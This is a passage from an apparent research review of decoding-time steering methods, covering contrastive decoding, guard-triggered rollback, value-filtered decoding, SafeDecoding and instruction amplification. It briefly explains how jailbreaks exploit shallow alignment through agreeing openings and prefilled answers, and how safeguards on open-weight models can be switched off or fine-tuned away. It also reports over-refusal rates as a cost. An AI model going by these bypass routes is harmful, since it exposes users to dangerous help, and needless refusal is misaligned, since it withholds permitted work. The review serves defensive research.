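After the subtraction, the program kept only the 20 highest-scoring tokens, then narrowed these to the smallest group that held 80% of the probability. In the example, this leaves only the first token for strengths up to 0.5. At 0.75 the program picks the second token about 30% of the time, and at 1 the choice is random. Flattening should therefore do little harm at low strengths and a great deal near 1.

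The appendix on implementation does not mention a plausibility cut, and these two cuts cannot replace one. Both rank tokens by their scores after the subtraction, so at α = 1 an absurd token can rank first and pass both cuts, as "Net-Message" ranked first in the earlier example. Original contrastive decoding also used a strength of 1, but its plausibility cut removed such tokens.

Flattening and the missing cut could together explain nearly all of the collapse at α = 1. Rerunning the pilot with the cut, or with the leading factor in the formula, would test this. The pilot is good evidence against plain subtraction at high strength, but weak evidence that contrasting with an unsafe model must ruin harmless answers. The lower harm rate is also hard to interpret, because incoherent text seldom helps anyone do harm.

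### Intervening after a warning

CARE itself waits for a sign of trouble before it changes anything:

1. The program holds back the latest 40 tokens in a buffer, so the user sees only the text before them.
2. After every 20 new tokens, a guard model, which is a separate classifier, reads the question and the whole answer so far, including the buffer, and labels the answer safe or unsafe.
3. If the label is "unsafe", the program deletes the buffer and returns the model to its state 40 tokens earlier.
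4. It generates 40 new tokens using some intervention, such as a contrast, and the guard checks again.
5. After five failed attempts, the program gives up and lets the answer continue, so harmful text can still reach the user.

Hu and colleagues tried several interventions at the fourth step. One leaves the logits alone and has the model write a short criticism of its own answer, starting with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The criticism becomes part of the answer, and the model continues from there. The table compares these versions with steering every token:

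| Method | Harmful responses | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast at every token, α = 1 | 6.55% | 0.01 |
| ARGS at every token | 11.59% | 53.12 |
| Rollback, then ordinary sampling | 10.06% | 58.34 |
| Rollback, then contrast, α = 1 | 4.57% | 49.63 |
| Rollback, then ARGS | 6.59% | 56.20 |
| Rollback, then only the fixed apology | 6.09% | 55.24 |
| Rollback, then self-criticism | 4.53% | 55.95 |

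Intervening only after a warning improved both measures for both logit methods. But the contrast method still seems to damage the text it changes. Its quality was nearly nine points lower than ordinary sampling, and since the program intervenes in only a minority of answers, it could be badly damaging most of those. Self-criticism was just as safe and lowered quality by about two points. Even the fixed apology, with no instruction to reflect, reduced harm more than ARGS did. For this model, once a guard has detected a problem, adding a few words to the text works at least as well as editing the logits.

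With self-criticism, the answer can awkwardly break off mid-sentence for an apology. When a user asked how to find out where a girl he liked lived, the program intervened three times in one answer.

With the contrast, quality after a rollback stayed between 57 and 58 at strengths of 0.25 and 0.5, then dropped to 54.53 at 0.75 and 49.63 at 1, as we would expect from flattening. Most of the reduction in harm also came at these higher strengths. Harm fell from 9.17% at 0.5 to 4.57% at 1, and some of that drop may again be due to text that makes less sense.

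The safety figures favour CARE because the same classifier triggers its rollbacks and scores the final answers. Most answers counted as harmful are therefore ones that CARE tried and failed to fix. Harmful text that the classifier misses triggers no rollback and isn't counted as harmful. Applying contrast at every token doesn't use the classifier during generation, so it lacks this advantage. Scoring the answers with a separate judge that isn't used to trigger interventions would give a fairer comparison.

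The number of tokens the program deletes matters more than the number of times it retries. With self-criticism, extra attempts stopped helping once the harm rate had fallen to about 4.5%, while longer buffers lowered it to about 1%. One likely reason is that an answer often goes wrong well before the classifier can detect it, so deleting only the latest tokens leaves the original error in place. Extra attempts and longer buffers both made users wait longer and slightly lowered quality.

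Hu and colleagues also tried a simpler version that goes back once and then applies the contrast to the rest of the answer. At full strength it lowered the harm rate further, to 3.54%, but quality fell to 45.41. At strengths up to 0.75 it was slightly less safe than the full version.

### Removing tokens that lead to unsafe endings

CARE reacts to harmful text that the model has already written. The method in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* instead checks each token before adding it to the text. It estimates V, here the probability that the original model would finish safely after that token. The method samples a token as usual and keeps it if the estimated V is at least a threshold c. Otherwise it samples up to 39 more and keeps the first that meets the threshold, or the one with the highest estimated V if none does.

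The control signal added to the logits is zero for tokens that pass and minus infinity for the others. The text stays the same until the model draws a token that fails. In the two-step example from the theory section, where answers are safe 10% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B, a threshold of 0.5 would remove A and leave B unchanged. Controlled Decoding, by contrast, shifts the probabilities whenever V differs between tokens, even if all of them are safe enough.

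The method comes with a guarantee, but it concerns unnecessary interventions rather than safety. Suppose that V is exact and that the original model answers a prompt safely with probability p. Among the answers that would have been safe, the share that the filter disturbs is then at most

c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

For p = 0.9, this is 11% at c = 0.5 and 1.2% at c = 0.1. The proof uses the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V)/V, which change as the answer grows. Among answers that end safely, the expected odds after the next token equal the current odds. A nonnegative quantity with this property can reach nine times its starting value in at most one case in nine. With p = 0.9, the odds start at 1/9, and V falls below 0.5 only if they rise above 1, nine times their starting value.

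In practice, a small network estimates V from the model's hidden state, and errors in its estimates can break this bound. The developers therefore set c using safe answers that they did not use for training. They find the lowest estimated V in each answer and set c so that no more than a chosen share of the answers, say 5%, ever fall below it. This limit then holds on average for new prompts of the same kind, even if the estimates are useless, so it does not measure how much harm the filter prevents.

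The table gives results for Mistral 7B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Without the filter, 84% of answers were safe.

| Chosen limit on disturbed safe answers | Answers left unchanged | Safe answers | Helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.2% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| 25% | 63.6% | 89.5% | 47.5% |
| 45% | 44.2% | 93.5% | 45.0% |
| 65% | 31.4% | 96.0% | 43.0% |
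| 85% | 12.8% | 96.0% | 42.0% |

At the strictest limit, the filter changed about 17 of every 100 answers but had no measurable effect on safety. If it changed 5% of the safe answers, they account for only about four of the 17, so the other 13 or so must have been among the 16 unsafe answers. The filter therefore seems to have interrupted most of the unsafe answers, but the model usually then wrote another unsafe one. A low threshold makes this likely. With c = 0.05, token A in the two-step example would pass, although 90% of its endings are unsafe.

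Higher limits improved safety but changed most answers. They also lowered helpfulness scores, though part of that fall is what the filter is meant to achieve, because many of the prompts ask for something harmful and the judge was instructed to count help with a crime as helpful and a refusal as unhelpful. The safety scores should also be treated with some caution, because the same Llama model labelled the training answers and judged the final ones.

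The filter sometimes makes a safe answer unsafe. When asked whether it knew how to make Molotov cocktails, the unfiltered model recommended legal alternatives, while the filtered one began to describe the device. Removing the tokens below the threshold can lower the overall chance of a safe answer when the values are estimates, although it never could if they were exact.

### Why the first tokens matter so much

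Both of these methods monitor the entire answer, but SafeDecoding changes only its first two tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) helps explain why this can work. It compared models before and after safety training and found that the training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens, just enough to produce a refusal. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment. When a model without safety training was made more likely to open with a simple refusal phrase, it became about as safe as a trained one.

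Changing logits only at the start of a response works because a refusal is the most natural continuation of "I cannot", even for a model with no safety training. A program can therefore stop intervening once the opening is right, which saves computation and avoids damaging later text.

Attackers can also exploit shallow alignment, which *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) calls a double-edged sword. The GCG attack searches for a prompt that makes the model begin its answer by agreeing, and other attacks supply the first words of the answer themselves. MOGU, a defence similar to SafeDecoding, intervenes on the first five tokens. According to the paper, such defences often need hand-tuned settings and give unstable results on borderline requests.

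Once an answer has opened with something other than a refusal, a model with shallow alignment gives nearly the same token probabilities as it would have without safety training. Contrasting the two sets of logits then leaves almost no difference to amplify. Running SafeDecoding for more tokens would therefore not stop attacks that supply a harmful opening, unless its expert had also learned to refuse partway through an answer, as Wang, Zhu and Cheng's small model did.

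The network may still contain the information needed to refuse late in an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and reads the hidden state there. A simple classifier can use that state to separate harmful from harmless answers, and the separation becomes clearer further into the answer. The hidden state at the last ordinary token gives a much weaker signal. The later parts of an answer are therefore vulnerable at least partly because the model's representation of harm does not affect its next-token probabilities. A program could use the marker to decide when to intervene, much as CARE uses its guard.

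### Steering only at some tokens

An exact value function V could be applied at every token, without choosing where to steer. Where every candidate token leads to the same chance of a good ending, log V is the same for all of them and cancels in the softmax. Real signals are noisy, so steering at such tokens changes the text without making a good ending more likely. A gate, which is a rule that decides at each token whether to apply the signal, can help by skipping these tokens.

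*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests several gates, which are rules for when to intervene. One gate opens at random, another only near the start of the answer, a third where the model's attention reaches far back in the text, and a fourth where the model is uncertain (high entropy). At each step where the gate is open, a value model rates the ten most probable tokens and the program adds the ratings to their logits.

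Using entropy to choose which tokens to steer worked best across almost the whole range, from steering a few tokens to steering nearly all. Choosing tokens at random did worst, so steering less often is not enough by itself. For harmful requests, steering only the opening worked about as well as using entropy when the program steered few tokens, but soon stopped improving. It did worse on ordinary requests. The uncertain tokens fell mostly near the start of answers to harmful requests and were spread more evenly in other answers. This fits the importance of early tokens for safety and suggests that helpfulness depends on choices throughout the text.

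The best results usually came from steering between 20% and 80% of tokens, with an entropy threshold of about 1.0. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of 1.03 and would just open the gate. The table gives average ratings by GPT-4o, from 1 to 10, for models without chat or safety training. Each entry shows no steering, steering at every token, and steering only at uncertain tokens:

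| Model | Harmful requests | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.27, 8.11, 8.17 | 6.66, 6.89, 6.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.63, 9.56, 9.34 | 7.17, 7.18, 7.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.53, 5.49, 5.33 | 3.99, 6.09, 6.25 |

Nearly all of the improvement on harmful requests comes from steering itself, and choosing which tokens to steer adds no consistent benefit. On ordinary requests, selective steering did slightly better for all three models, but with 100 requests per test, only the gain for Qwen3-4B looks more than marginal. The stronger result is that the program can leave many tokens unsteered with little loss in performance.

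When Hu, Zhang and colleagues steered every token, raising the strength sometimes made answers to ordinary requests much worse. The models tolerated higher strengths when fewer tokens were steered. The best strength for steering every token may be too low for a selective method, so comparing the two at the same strength can be misleading. The researchers also tested the models on TruthfulQA, but they scored the answers with a general reward model, so those results don't show whether the answers became more accurate.

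An entropy gate, like DeCoRe, does little when the model is confident. If a jailbreak makes the model give "Sure" a probability of 0.95 and "I" 0.05, the entropy is only 0.20, so the gate stays closed at the token that matters most. The tests used plainly worded harmful requests, so they don't show whether the gate fails in this case. Hu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge more generally that some low-entropy tokens can have large effects later.

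Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, base the gate on the guide's certainty instead of the main model's. They started from MARA, an existing method in which a guide network with 4 million parameters accepts or rejects each token that the main model proposes. They found that the guide gave nearly equal probabilities to accepting and rejecting most tokens, on harmful and harmless requests alike. Their gate multiplies the guide's confidence by the rarity of the proposed word, which gives low scores to common words such as "the", and opens when the product is high compared with recent tokens.

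This skipped about half of the interventions. It also beat a gate that opened equally often but at random. On three safety datasets, the share of comparisons it won exceeded the share it lost by an average of 6 to 12 percentage points, so the choice of tokens mattered, as it did with entropy.

Zhu and colleagues report consistent gains in both safety and helpfulness, but the comparison with steering at every token is less favourable than that suggests. Their overall preference score rose in nearly every case, but it is close to the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. For the three Mistral models, selective steering was less harmless than full steering in eight of nine comparisons. In the most extreme case, it won by 28.9 points on helpfulness and lost by 19.6 on harmlessness, for an overall gain of 4.7. On these models, selective steering mostly traded harmlessness for helpfulness.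 The results for Llama 3.1 8B are better evidence of a real improvement, since harmlessness rose on all three datasets and helpfulness on two.

### Models that reason before they answer

Hu, Zhang and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens in their sparse steering experiments. A reasoning model may write a thousand or more tokens before its answer, and the ones that determine whether it helps or refuses may be anywhere in that reasoning. Rules that set when to intervene by token position are the most likely to fail, as SafeDecoding did in Mia and colleagues' test on Qwen3.5-4B, where it nearly eliminated the reasoning.

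*ShallowDefend* (2026) suggests where the important tokens might be. It trains a model to write an assessment of the request, then a decision, then the response. The paper compared the trained model's probabilities with those of an unaligned version at each token. The difference was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded, whereas in shallow alignment it is concentrated in the first few tokens. For a model like this, steering only the first two tokens would miss the point where the two versions differ most, but steering around the decision might still be enough.

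That model follows a fixed format, with a marked place for the decision. General reasoning models have no such marker, and may reach a decision early, reverse it later, or never state it. A gate based on entropy or a value function could in principle find where to intervene without a marker, but long reasoning also contains many uncertain tokens unrelated to safety. Trade-off curves measured on short answers therefore can't be used to choose settings for these models. That would require new curves, with separate strengths for the reasoning and the answer, and a check at each setting that the model still reasons.

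## Cost, access and use outside research

Generating one token normally takes one pass through the model. Contrasting two prompts takes two passes, and DExperts takes three because it uses two helper models, though a pass through a small helper takes little compute. The number of passes gives a rough idea of how much compute a method needs, but few developers publish measurements. Of the five contrastive methods in the survey by Si and colleagues, only DoLa came with figures for running time or memory.

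### Running time and memory

Si and colleagues timed DoLa and ROSE on the written questions of MT-Bench. The table shows the average seconds per answer, with DoLa using the lower layers. The last two columns show each method's time per token divided by that of ordinary decoding, to adjust for answer length.

| Model | Ordinary | DoLa | ROSE | DoLa, per token | ROSE, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
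| Mistral 7B | 8.9 | 10.8 | 18.7 | 1.61× | 1.99× |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.6 | 10.4 | 19.3 | 1.65× | 2.04× |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1 | 15.4 | 20.4 | 2.06× | 1.96× |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.6 | 37.0 | 68.6 | 1.73× | 2.00× |

ROSE took almost exactly twice as long per token, as expected, since it runs the model twice for each token. It needs little extra memory because both prompts use the same copy of the model. On Llama 2, peak memory rose from about 26 to 27 gigabytes. A server could process the two prompts in parallel to shorten the wait, but the second prompt would still take up capacity that could serve another user.

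DoLa gets its early-layer predictions from the pass that the model makes anyway, but the program also has to multiply the output of every candidate layer by the output matrix. A 32-layer model has eight candidate layers in each half. For Llama 2 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the eight multiplications add about 16% to the arithmetic of a normal pass. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 128,000 tokens, they add about 52%, which probably explains why DoLa slowed that model the most. The measured slowdowns were about 50 percentage points higher than these estimates for both models, so faster code might reduce them.

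The time to generate a whole answer increased less, by 13% to 51%, because DoLa's answers were a quarter to a third shorter. They were about equally short whether DoLa used the lower or the upper layers, which suggests that the cause was something both versions share, perhaps the repetition penalty, rather than the choice of layers. The shorter answers received nearly the same or better grades.

SafeDecoding adds much less computation because it runs its expert model for only two tokens. Xu and colleagues measured 1.03 times the normal time per token on Llama 2 and 1.07 times on Vicuna. In a 300-token answer, two extra passes would add less than 1%. The rest of the measured increase may come from processing the prompt with the expert model and from short refusals, where two tokens are a larger share of the answer.

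The expert doesn't need a full second copy of the model in memory either, because Xu and colleagues trained it with LoRA, which stores the changes to a model as a small set of additional numbers. A program can keep one copy of the original model and apply the changes only when running the expert.

AlignBeam's default setting is slow because it writes three answers and has a judge model choose one. Chawla and colleagues report that it takes 4.6 to 6.6 times the normal time per answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average rose from 3.3 to 16.9 seconds. Completing the three answers took about 69% of that time, and another 30%, about five seconds, went to the few tokens for which AlignBeam mixes two models' predictions. If ordinary answers ran to the 150-token limit, running the models for those few tokens should take only about half a second, so most of the mixing time must go to other work, perhaps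 translating between the two vocabularies.

The setting that uses the least compute generates one answer, mixes only three tokens and uses no judge. It takes about twice the normal time and keeps roughly 80% of the safety gain.

Chawla and colleagues also list slowdowns of 4.8 to 5.4 times for contrastive decoding and 4.9 to 5.4 times for proxy-tuning. These figures come from a program that generated three candidates per request, so they overstate the slowdown for a single answer. They also list a slowdown of 2.4 to 3.2 times for starting each answer with a fixed refusal sentence, which needs no extra passes. Longer answers or slow code must explain that slowdown, and could have inflated the other figures too.

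A smaller helper model saves computing but can make the method worse. Chawla and colleagues used Qwen2.5 chat models as helpers to protect a 7-billion-parameter base model from the same family. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter helper with a 0.5-billion-parameter one lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests in HarmBench's standard set from 94.6% to 70.7%. Wrong refusals of harmless requests that look suspicious rose from 41.1% to 62.8%.

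Prompts slow generation less than most of these methods. Xu and colleagues found that Self-Reminder increased the time per token by about 1%. Si and colleagues found that Goal Prioritization added about 800 tokens to Llama 2's input but reduced the average time per answer from 8.6 to 8.2 seconds. A model can read a whole prompt in one pass, and the answers were shorter. Adding a fixed direction to the hidden states also had almost no effect on the time per token.

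### Who can change the logits

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are available to download, can in principle use all of these methods. Customers who reach a model only through a company's interface have far fewer options. Si and colleagues conclude that these customers can use only prompts, because the other methods need access to the logits or the model's internals.

These methods can sometimes work without full access to the logits. Some interfaces return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and DExperts reduced toxicity in GPT-3 using only the top 100 tokens. Logit bias, a setting that adds a fixed number to the logits of chosen tokens, can also partly substitute for full access. It can reproduce a fixed table of word statistics, but not a signal that depends on the text so far. For example, a bias against "Sure" would apply throughout the answer, including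 where the word is harmless.

A customer could change the bias for each token by requesting one token at a time, but a 300-token answer would then take 300 requests. Steering only the first two tokens would be more practical, provided the interface lets the model continue an answer the customer has started. DoLa would still be impossible because it needs the hidden states of early layers, which ordinary token probabilities do not include.

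Most methods that combine two models also require the models to share a vocabulary. SafeDecoding meets this requirement by fine-tuning a copy of the protected model, which a customer without access to the weights can't do. AlignBeam works without a shared vocabulary, but it still needs the main model's probabilities for the tokens that the safety model proposes.

The operator can also change or remove an intervention without modifying the model, which Si and colleagues count as an advantage. When a new jailbreak appears, a company could quickly add a defence, test it on some of its users and withdraw it if it causes problems. It could also apply stricter rules for one customer than for another.

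These methods are a weak safeguard for models that people can download, because someone who wants harmful answers can run the model with ordinary decoding. Safety training can also be removed, and Chawla and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can greatly reduce refusals. But fine-tuning takes some work, while switching off a decoding method may only require changing a setting. A company that runs the model on its own servers doesn't have this problem, because its users don't control the decoding. The risk is smaller for factuality, since users who want accurate answers have no reason to turn the method off.

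### DoLa in Hugging Face Transformers

The clearest sign of adoption is DoLa's inclusion in Transformers, Hugging Face's software library for running open-weight models. When Chuang and another developer added it, a post on Hugging Face called the method "simple yet extremely impressive". The addition let users turn DoLa on with a single setting.

An earlier version of Hugging Face's library guide, *Generation strategies*, recommends much the same DoLa settings that Chuang and colleagues used. Its example asks a 1.7-billion-parameter model for the world's highest peak. With DoLa, the model correctly names Mount Everest, but then gives its height as almost 9.5 kilometres, over 600 metres too high, and says that its Nepali name is "Himalaya". The example shows that false details can follow a correct opening, though one answer from a small model is not a test of the method.

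Hugging Face's Transformers library no longer includes DoLa. The release notes in *pypi transformers 4.56.0* list it as a removed decoding strategy, with its code having moved to a separate online repository a few versions earlier. *Generation*, the documentation for version 5.11.0, lists greedy decoding, sampling, beam search and assisted decoding as the built-in methods. People can still use DoLa by loading its generation code from the repository.

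Hugging Face's *Transformers v5 release notes* give low usage as the reason for moving some other decoding features, but do not mention DoLa there, so DoLa's move doesn't show that few people used it. Whatever the reason, using DoLa now takes an extra step.

The repository's code also differs from the published method when it handles several prompts at once. DoLa chooses an early layer separately for each token of each answer, but the Hugging Face code averages the layer differences across all the prompts in a batch and uses one layer for all of them. One person's answer could therefore depend on the other prompts in the batch. This would not matter in an experiment that runs one question at a time, but it could make results hard to reproduce on a busy server.

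The main library still supports other changes to the logits. Users can supply a logits processor, a piece of code that receives the text so far and the current scores and returns new scores. The processor can apply a fixed table or run a second model to compute a contrast. The library also accepts a "negative prompt" for classifier-free guidance, which contrasts the model's predictions under two prompts using the formula with the leading factor. Hugging Face describes the negative-prompt feature as experimental and says custom processors are intended for advanced users.

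### Evidence of practical use

Software support makes a method available, but it doesn't show that people use it. Si, Xu and Chawla and their colleagues discuss practical advantages in their papers, but none of them names a product that uses DoLa, ROSE, SafeDecoding or AlignBeam. This is weak evidence about what companies do privately, since a company could change its decoding without announcing it.

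Watermarking, which can also work by changing logits, is better established. Si and colleagues say developers increasingly use it in real deployments. The version they tested needs no second model and isn't meant to make text more accurate or safer, so its use doesn't show that contrasting logits is worth the cost in a commercial service.

In an experiment close to practical use, Chawla and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on wealth-management conversations, which made it somewhat less safe, and then applied AlignBeam. The share of harmless answers rose from 95.2% to 98.2% on standard HarmBench requests and from 75.7% to 85.0% on Sorry-Bench, another set of harmful requests. On the longer, disguised requests of WildJailbreak, the share fell from 81.4% to 62.9%. The model with AlignBeam also refused 53 of 100 harmless requests, based on a count of refusal phrases. A bank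 would have good reason to reject AlignBeam on these results, even if the extra computing were free.

### How current the tested models are

Most of the evidence comes from models that are now old. Si and colleagues surveyed 27 papers, which also cover prompts and edits to hidden states. Ten of the papers tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the most common choice, and eight tested the 13-billion-parameter version, the next most common. About half of the methods were never tested on models above roughly 12 billion parameters. All five models in the SafeDecoding experiments date from 2023.

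Later tests extend this range somewhat. Si and colleagues ran DoLa and ROSE on Llama 3.1 70B, and Da Silva and colleagues ran DoLa on Qwen 2 72B. Chawla and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter safety model to protect the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. Refusals of plainly worded harmful requests rose from 16.4% to 87.3%, while wrongful refusals of suspicious-looking but harmless requests rose from 8.2% to 30.2%. So a small safety model can still have a large effect on a model more than twenty times its size, though wrongful refusals increase much as they do on smaller models.

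The newest model in any of these steering experiments is Qwen3.5-4B, on which Mia and colleagues tested SafeDecoding with poor results. That model is small, and none of the experiments used a leading open-weight model of 2026. The overhead of a second pass should carry over to those models reasonably well, because it depends mainly on the amount of computation. The benefits are much harder to predict, since DoLa's gains mostly disappeared on the successors to the first LLaMA models.

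## Do these methods lack a general way to steer?

DExperts steers with a model trained on abusive comments, ROSE with a prompt that invites harm, and DoLa with one of the model's own early layers. None of these would help someone who wanted shorter answers, or answers a child could follow. Such cases suggest a general objection to steering through the logits:

1. Each control signal encodes one contrast, which someone chose before generation began.
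2. A new aim therefore needs a new contrast, such as another expert, another pair of prompts or another choice of layers.
3. So these methods have no general mechanism for flexible steering.

The first two steps hold for nearly every method described so far. Whether the conclusion follows depends on how hard it is to make a new contrast. This is a serious obstacle when it requires collecting 160,000 toxic comments, but some methods only require typing a sentence.

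Nobody seems to have published this argument in full. Si and colleagues come closest. They write that most training-free methods serve a single purpose and that developers test them only for that purpose, but they are criticizing the testing rather than what the methods could do. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Adversarial Contrastive Decoding, supply part of the second step when they object that earlier methods need extra models for the contrast. Fu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, similarly object that when models are trained for several aims, each new aim can require substantial retraining.

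### Counting the published aims

The survey by Si and colleagues lists the target of each of its 27 methods. The possible targets are safety, resistance to jailbreaks, truthfulness and bias.

| Where the method acts | Methods | Methods with more than one target |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 7 | 0 |
| Hidden states or weights | 13 | 4 |
| Logits | 6 | 0 |
| Repeated rewriting of the answer | 1 | 1 |

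Three of the six logit methods (DoLa, Induce-then-Contrast and DeCoRe) target truthfulness, and the other three (ROSE, Self-CD and DeAL) target safety. These single targets are little evidence that the methods can't steer more generally, because they only reflect what the developers set out to do. None of the seven prompting methods has more than one target either, yet anyone can write a prompt for a different aim.

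The survey also covers only work on trustworthiness, so it leaves out methods for style or personalisation. It lists DeAL as a safety method, although Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024) also tested it on required keywords, length limits and helpfulness.

### Turning up an instruction

Some methods take their aim from ordinary language. They run the model with and without an instruction and use the difference as the control signal:

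(1 + λ) × z_with − λ × z_without

This is again the subtraction formula with the leading factor. At λ = −1 the instruction has no effect, and at λ = 0 the formula gives plain prompting. Values above 0 exaggerate the difference the instruction makes.

Suppose a model is explaining a law of physics, and an instruction to write for children raises the probability of "push" from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowers that of "force" from 0.6 to 0.3. With the instruction alone, the two words are equally likely. At λ = 1, "push" is six times as likely as "force", and at λ = 2 it is 36 times as likely.

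In text generation, this is called classifier-free guidance. The name comes from image generation, where the same contrast, between predictions made with and without a caption, replaced a separate classifier that checked whether the image matched the caption. It is usually written as z_without + γ × (z_with − z_without), which is the same formula with γ = 1 + λ.

*Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) uses the formula to control how much an answer depends on facts about the user. The researchers told a Llama 2 chat model "I am a toddler" and asked about Newton's second law. The answer was a formal account at λ = −3, but at λ = 3 it included giggling and talk of chasing a toy. Strong negative settings can also introduce errors. When the user instead mentioned a poor grade in school science, the answer at λ = −3 wrongly called Newton's second law the law of torque.

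He and colleagues tested whether people notice the difference by having 15 participants read 70 film descriptions each. Each description was for someone who liked a certain genre, often one that didn't match the film, and participants rated how personalised it was from 1 to 5. Ratings rose with λ, with a rank correlation of 0.67, and descriptions generated with higher values were rated more personalised than those from the plain prompt at λ = 0. The plain prompt is a proper control because it contains the same instruction.

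But the participants rated personalisation, which is not the same as quality. When a comedy fan asked about *Blade Runner 2049*, the model given the plain prompt warned that the film might not make them laugh. At the highest setting, it described humorous exchanges between the film's androids and called one actor's delivery campy. The warning would probably be more useful to a comedy fan choosing a film. Strong steering also lowered accuracy on a set of science questions, by at most 4.6% at λ = 3.

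Repeatedly asking the model to make its answer more personalised is a simpler method that also raised personalisation reliably, but each round adds computation. Context Steering takes about twice the computation of a plain prompt.

The same code can serve different aims. It implements context-aware decoding when the extra text is a document, and something close to CoCA when the text is a safety instruction. Pan and colleagues describe CoCA as amplifying a model's response to a safety prompt. The second step of the objection is still literally true, since each aim needs its own contrast, but making one takes no more work than writing the instruction.

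This flexibility depends on the model already responding to the instruction. The formula has nothing to amplify if the model ignores the instruction, and it amplifies any misunderstanding of it. Asking the model to be truthful also can't supply a fact that it never learned.

Amplification also strengthens side effects of the wording. He and colleagues point out that a statement such as "I am of low STEM proficiency" indicates the reader's level but also makes science a more likely topic. When they use their formula in reverse to estimate how strongly a text reflects a trait, they contrast the statement with its opposite to cancel the effect of the shared topic. They also say it is unclear how to apply several contexts to different parts of an answer, and they expect the steering effect to weaken when the input is long.

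### Letting a judge set the strength

Xia and Deng (2026), in *SDA*, use nearly the same formula but adjust the strength for each request. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers the request without any special instruction.
2. GPT-4.1 gives the answer a score S of up to 100 for the chosen aim, such as honesty.
3. The program converts the score into a factor a, which is larger for worse answers: a = 2 × (1 / (1 + exp(1 − 100/S)) − 0.5).
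4. The model writes a new answer. For each token, the program computes log P = log P₂ + k × a × (log P₂ − log P₁), where P₂ is the probability with an instruction describing the aim and P₁ is the probability without it.

The product k × a plays the role of λ in Context Steering. The experiments used k = 2, which gives these strengths:

| Judge's score | a | Strength, k × a | Odds of "push" against "force" |
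|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 75 | 0.165 | 0.33 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 50 | 0.462 | 0.92 | 5.2 to 1 |
| 25 | 0.905 | 1.81 | 26 to 1 |

A perfect score doesn't leave the model alone. It leaves the model with the instruction and no amplification, which is plain prompting.

The program then lowers the temperature wherever the instruction changes the probabilities. It starts from 0.6 and halves the temperature for every 0.01 of Jensen–Shannon divergence between P₁ and P₂, down to a minimum of 0.2. A divergence of about 0.016, out of a possible 0.69, is enough to reach the minimum, so the method is close to greedy decoding wherever the instruction matters. In the example with "push" and "force", the divergence is about 0.055, and odds of 5.2 to 1 become roughly 4,000 to 1.

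Xia and Deng tested eight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Vicuna and DeepSeek-R1 distilled families. GPT-4.1 scored answers generated with and without the method. The main reported gains were 64.4% for helpfulness, 30% for honesty and 11.5% for harmlessness. Each gain is wins minus losses, divided by total comparisons, so a 30% gain could mean that the method won 60% of comparisons and lost 30%.

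There are two versions of each average, one covering all the answers and one that leaves out comparisons with nonsensical or irrelevant answers:

| Aim | All answers | After removing nonsensical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 61.2% | 64.4% |
| Honesty | 28.4% | 30.0% |
| Harmlessness | 11.5% | 10.6% |

The headline uses the higher figure each time. The two figures differ little on average but can differ a lot for a single model. On HarmfulQA, one of two sets of harmful requests, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's harmlessness rose 21.1% across all answers but fell 0.7% when nonsensical answers were excluded. Across all answers, harmlessness fell 8.6% for Vicuna-7B and 1.0% for Llama 2 70B. Every model improved on the other set, BeaverTails.

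No run used the instruction without amplification, which is the most important comparison here. The baseline model had neither, so some or even most of the gain could come from the instruction. A further experiment on Llama 2 7B separated the change to the logits from the change in temperature, but both versions included the instruction. Running the method with a = 0 and a fixed temperature would show how much of the gain comes from the instruction alone.

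Another problem is that GPT-4.1 both sets the strength and scores the final answers, under nearly the same criteria. In the longer version of the paper, *SDA* (2025), the instruction for summaries tells the model to make sure its summary "would score highly on clarity, relevance, and completeness", and the judge's criteria are clarity, relevance and comprehensiveness. Answers that suit this judge might suit a human reader, or even a different judge, less well.

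The best strength also varies with the aim. The longer version reports gains for four values of k on the first 100 requests from each dataset:

| k | Empathy | Honesty | Harmlessness, BeaverTails | Harmlessness, HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 23% | 7% | 5% |
| 2 | 94% | 40% | 2% | 7% |
| 3 | 92% | 19% | −8% | 2% |
| 4 | 88% | 1% | 4% | −5% |

The differences in harmlessness could be due to chance because there were so few requests. For honesty, the drop from 40% to 1% is harder to attribute to chance. Empathy hardly changed over the same range.

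*SDA* shows that an instruction can steer the same program toward very different aims. Xia and Deng tested opposite aims on the same harmful requests. One instruction asked for harmless answers, and the other asked for useful answers without "overly cautious language". The second instruction raised helpfulness by 37.7% on BeaverTails and 46.8% on HarmfulQA. Such flexible steering can make a model less safe as well as safer.

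### Steering by any score

An instruction isn't always the best way to express an aim. Checking whether a summary has at most ten words takes one line of code, but models often ignore a request for ten words. DeAL uses the check itself. For each token, the program

1. takes the model's most probable candidates, typically five or ten;
2. lets the model continue greedily from each one for up to 32 tokens;
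3. scores the resulting text with whatever function the user has supplied; and
4. adds λ times that score to the log-probability of the text so far and picks the best candidate.

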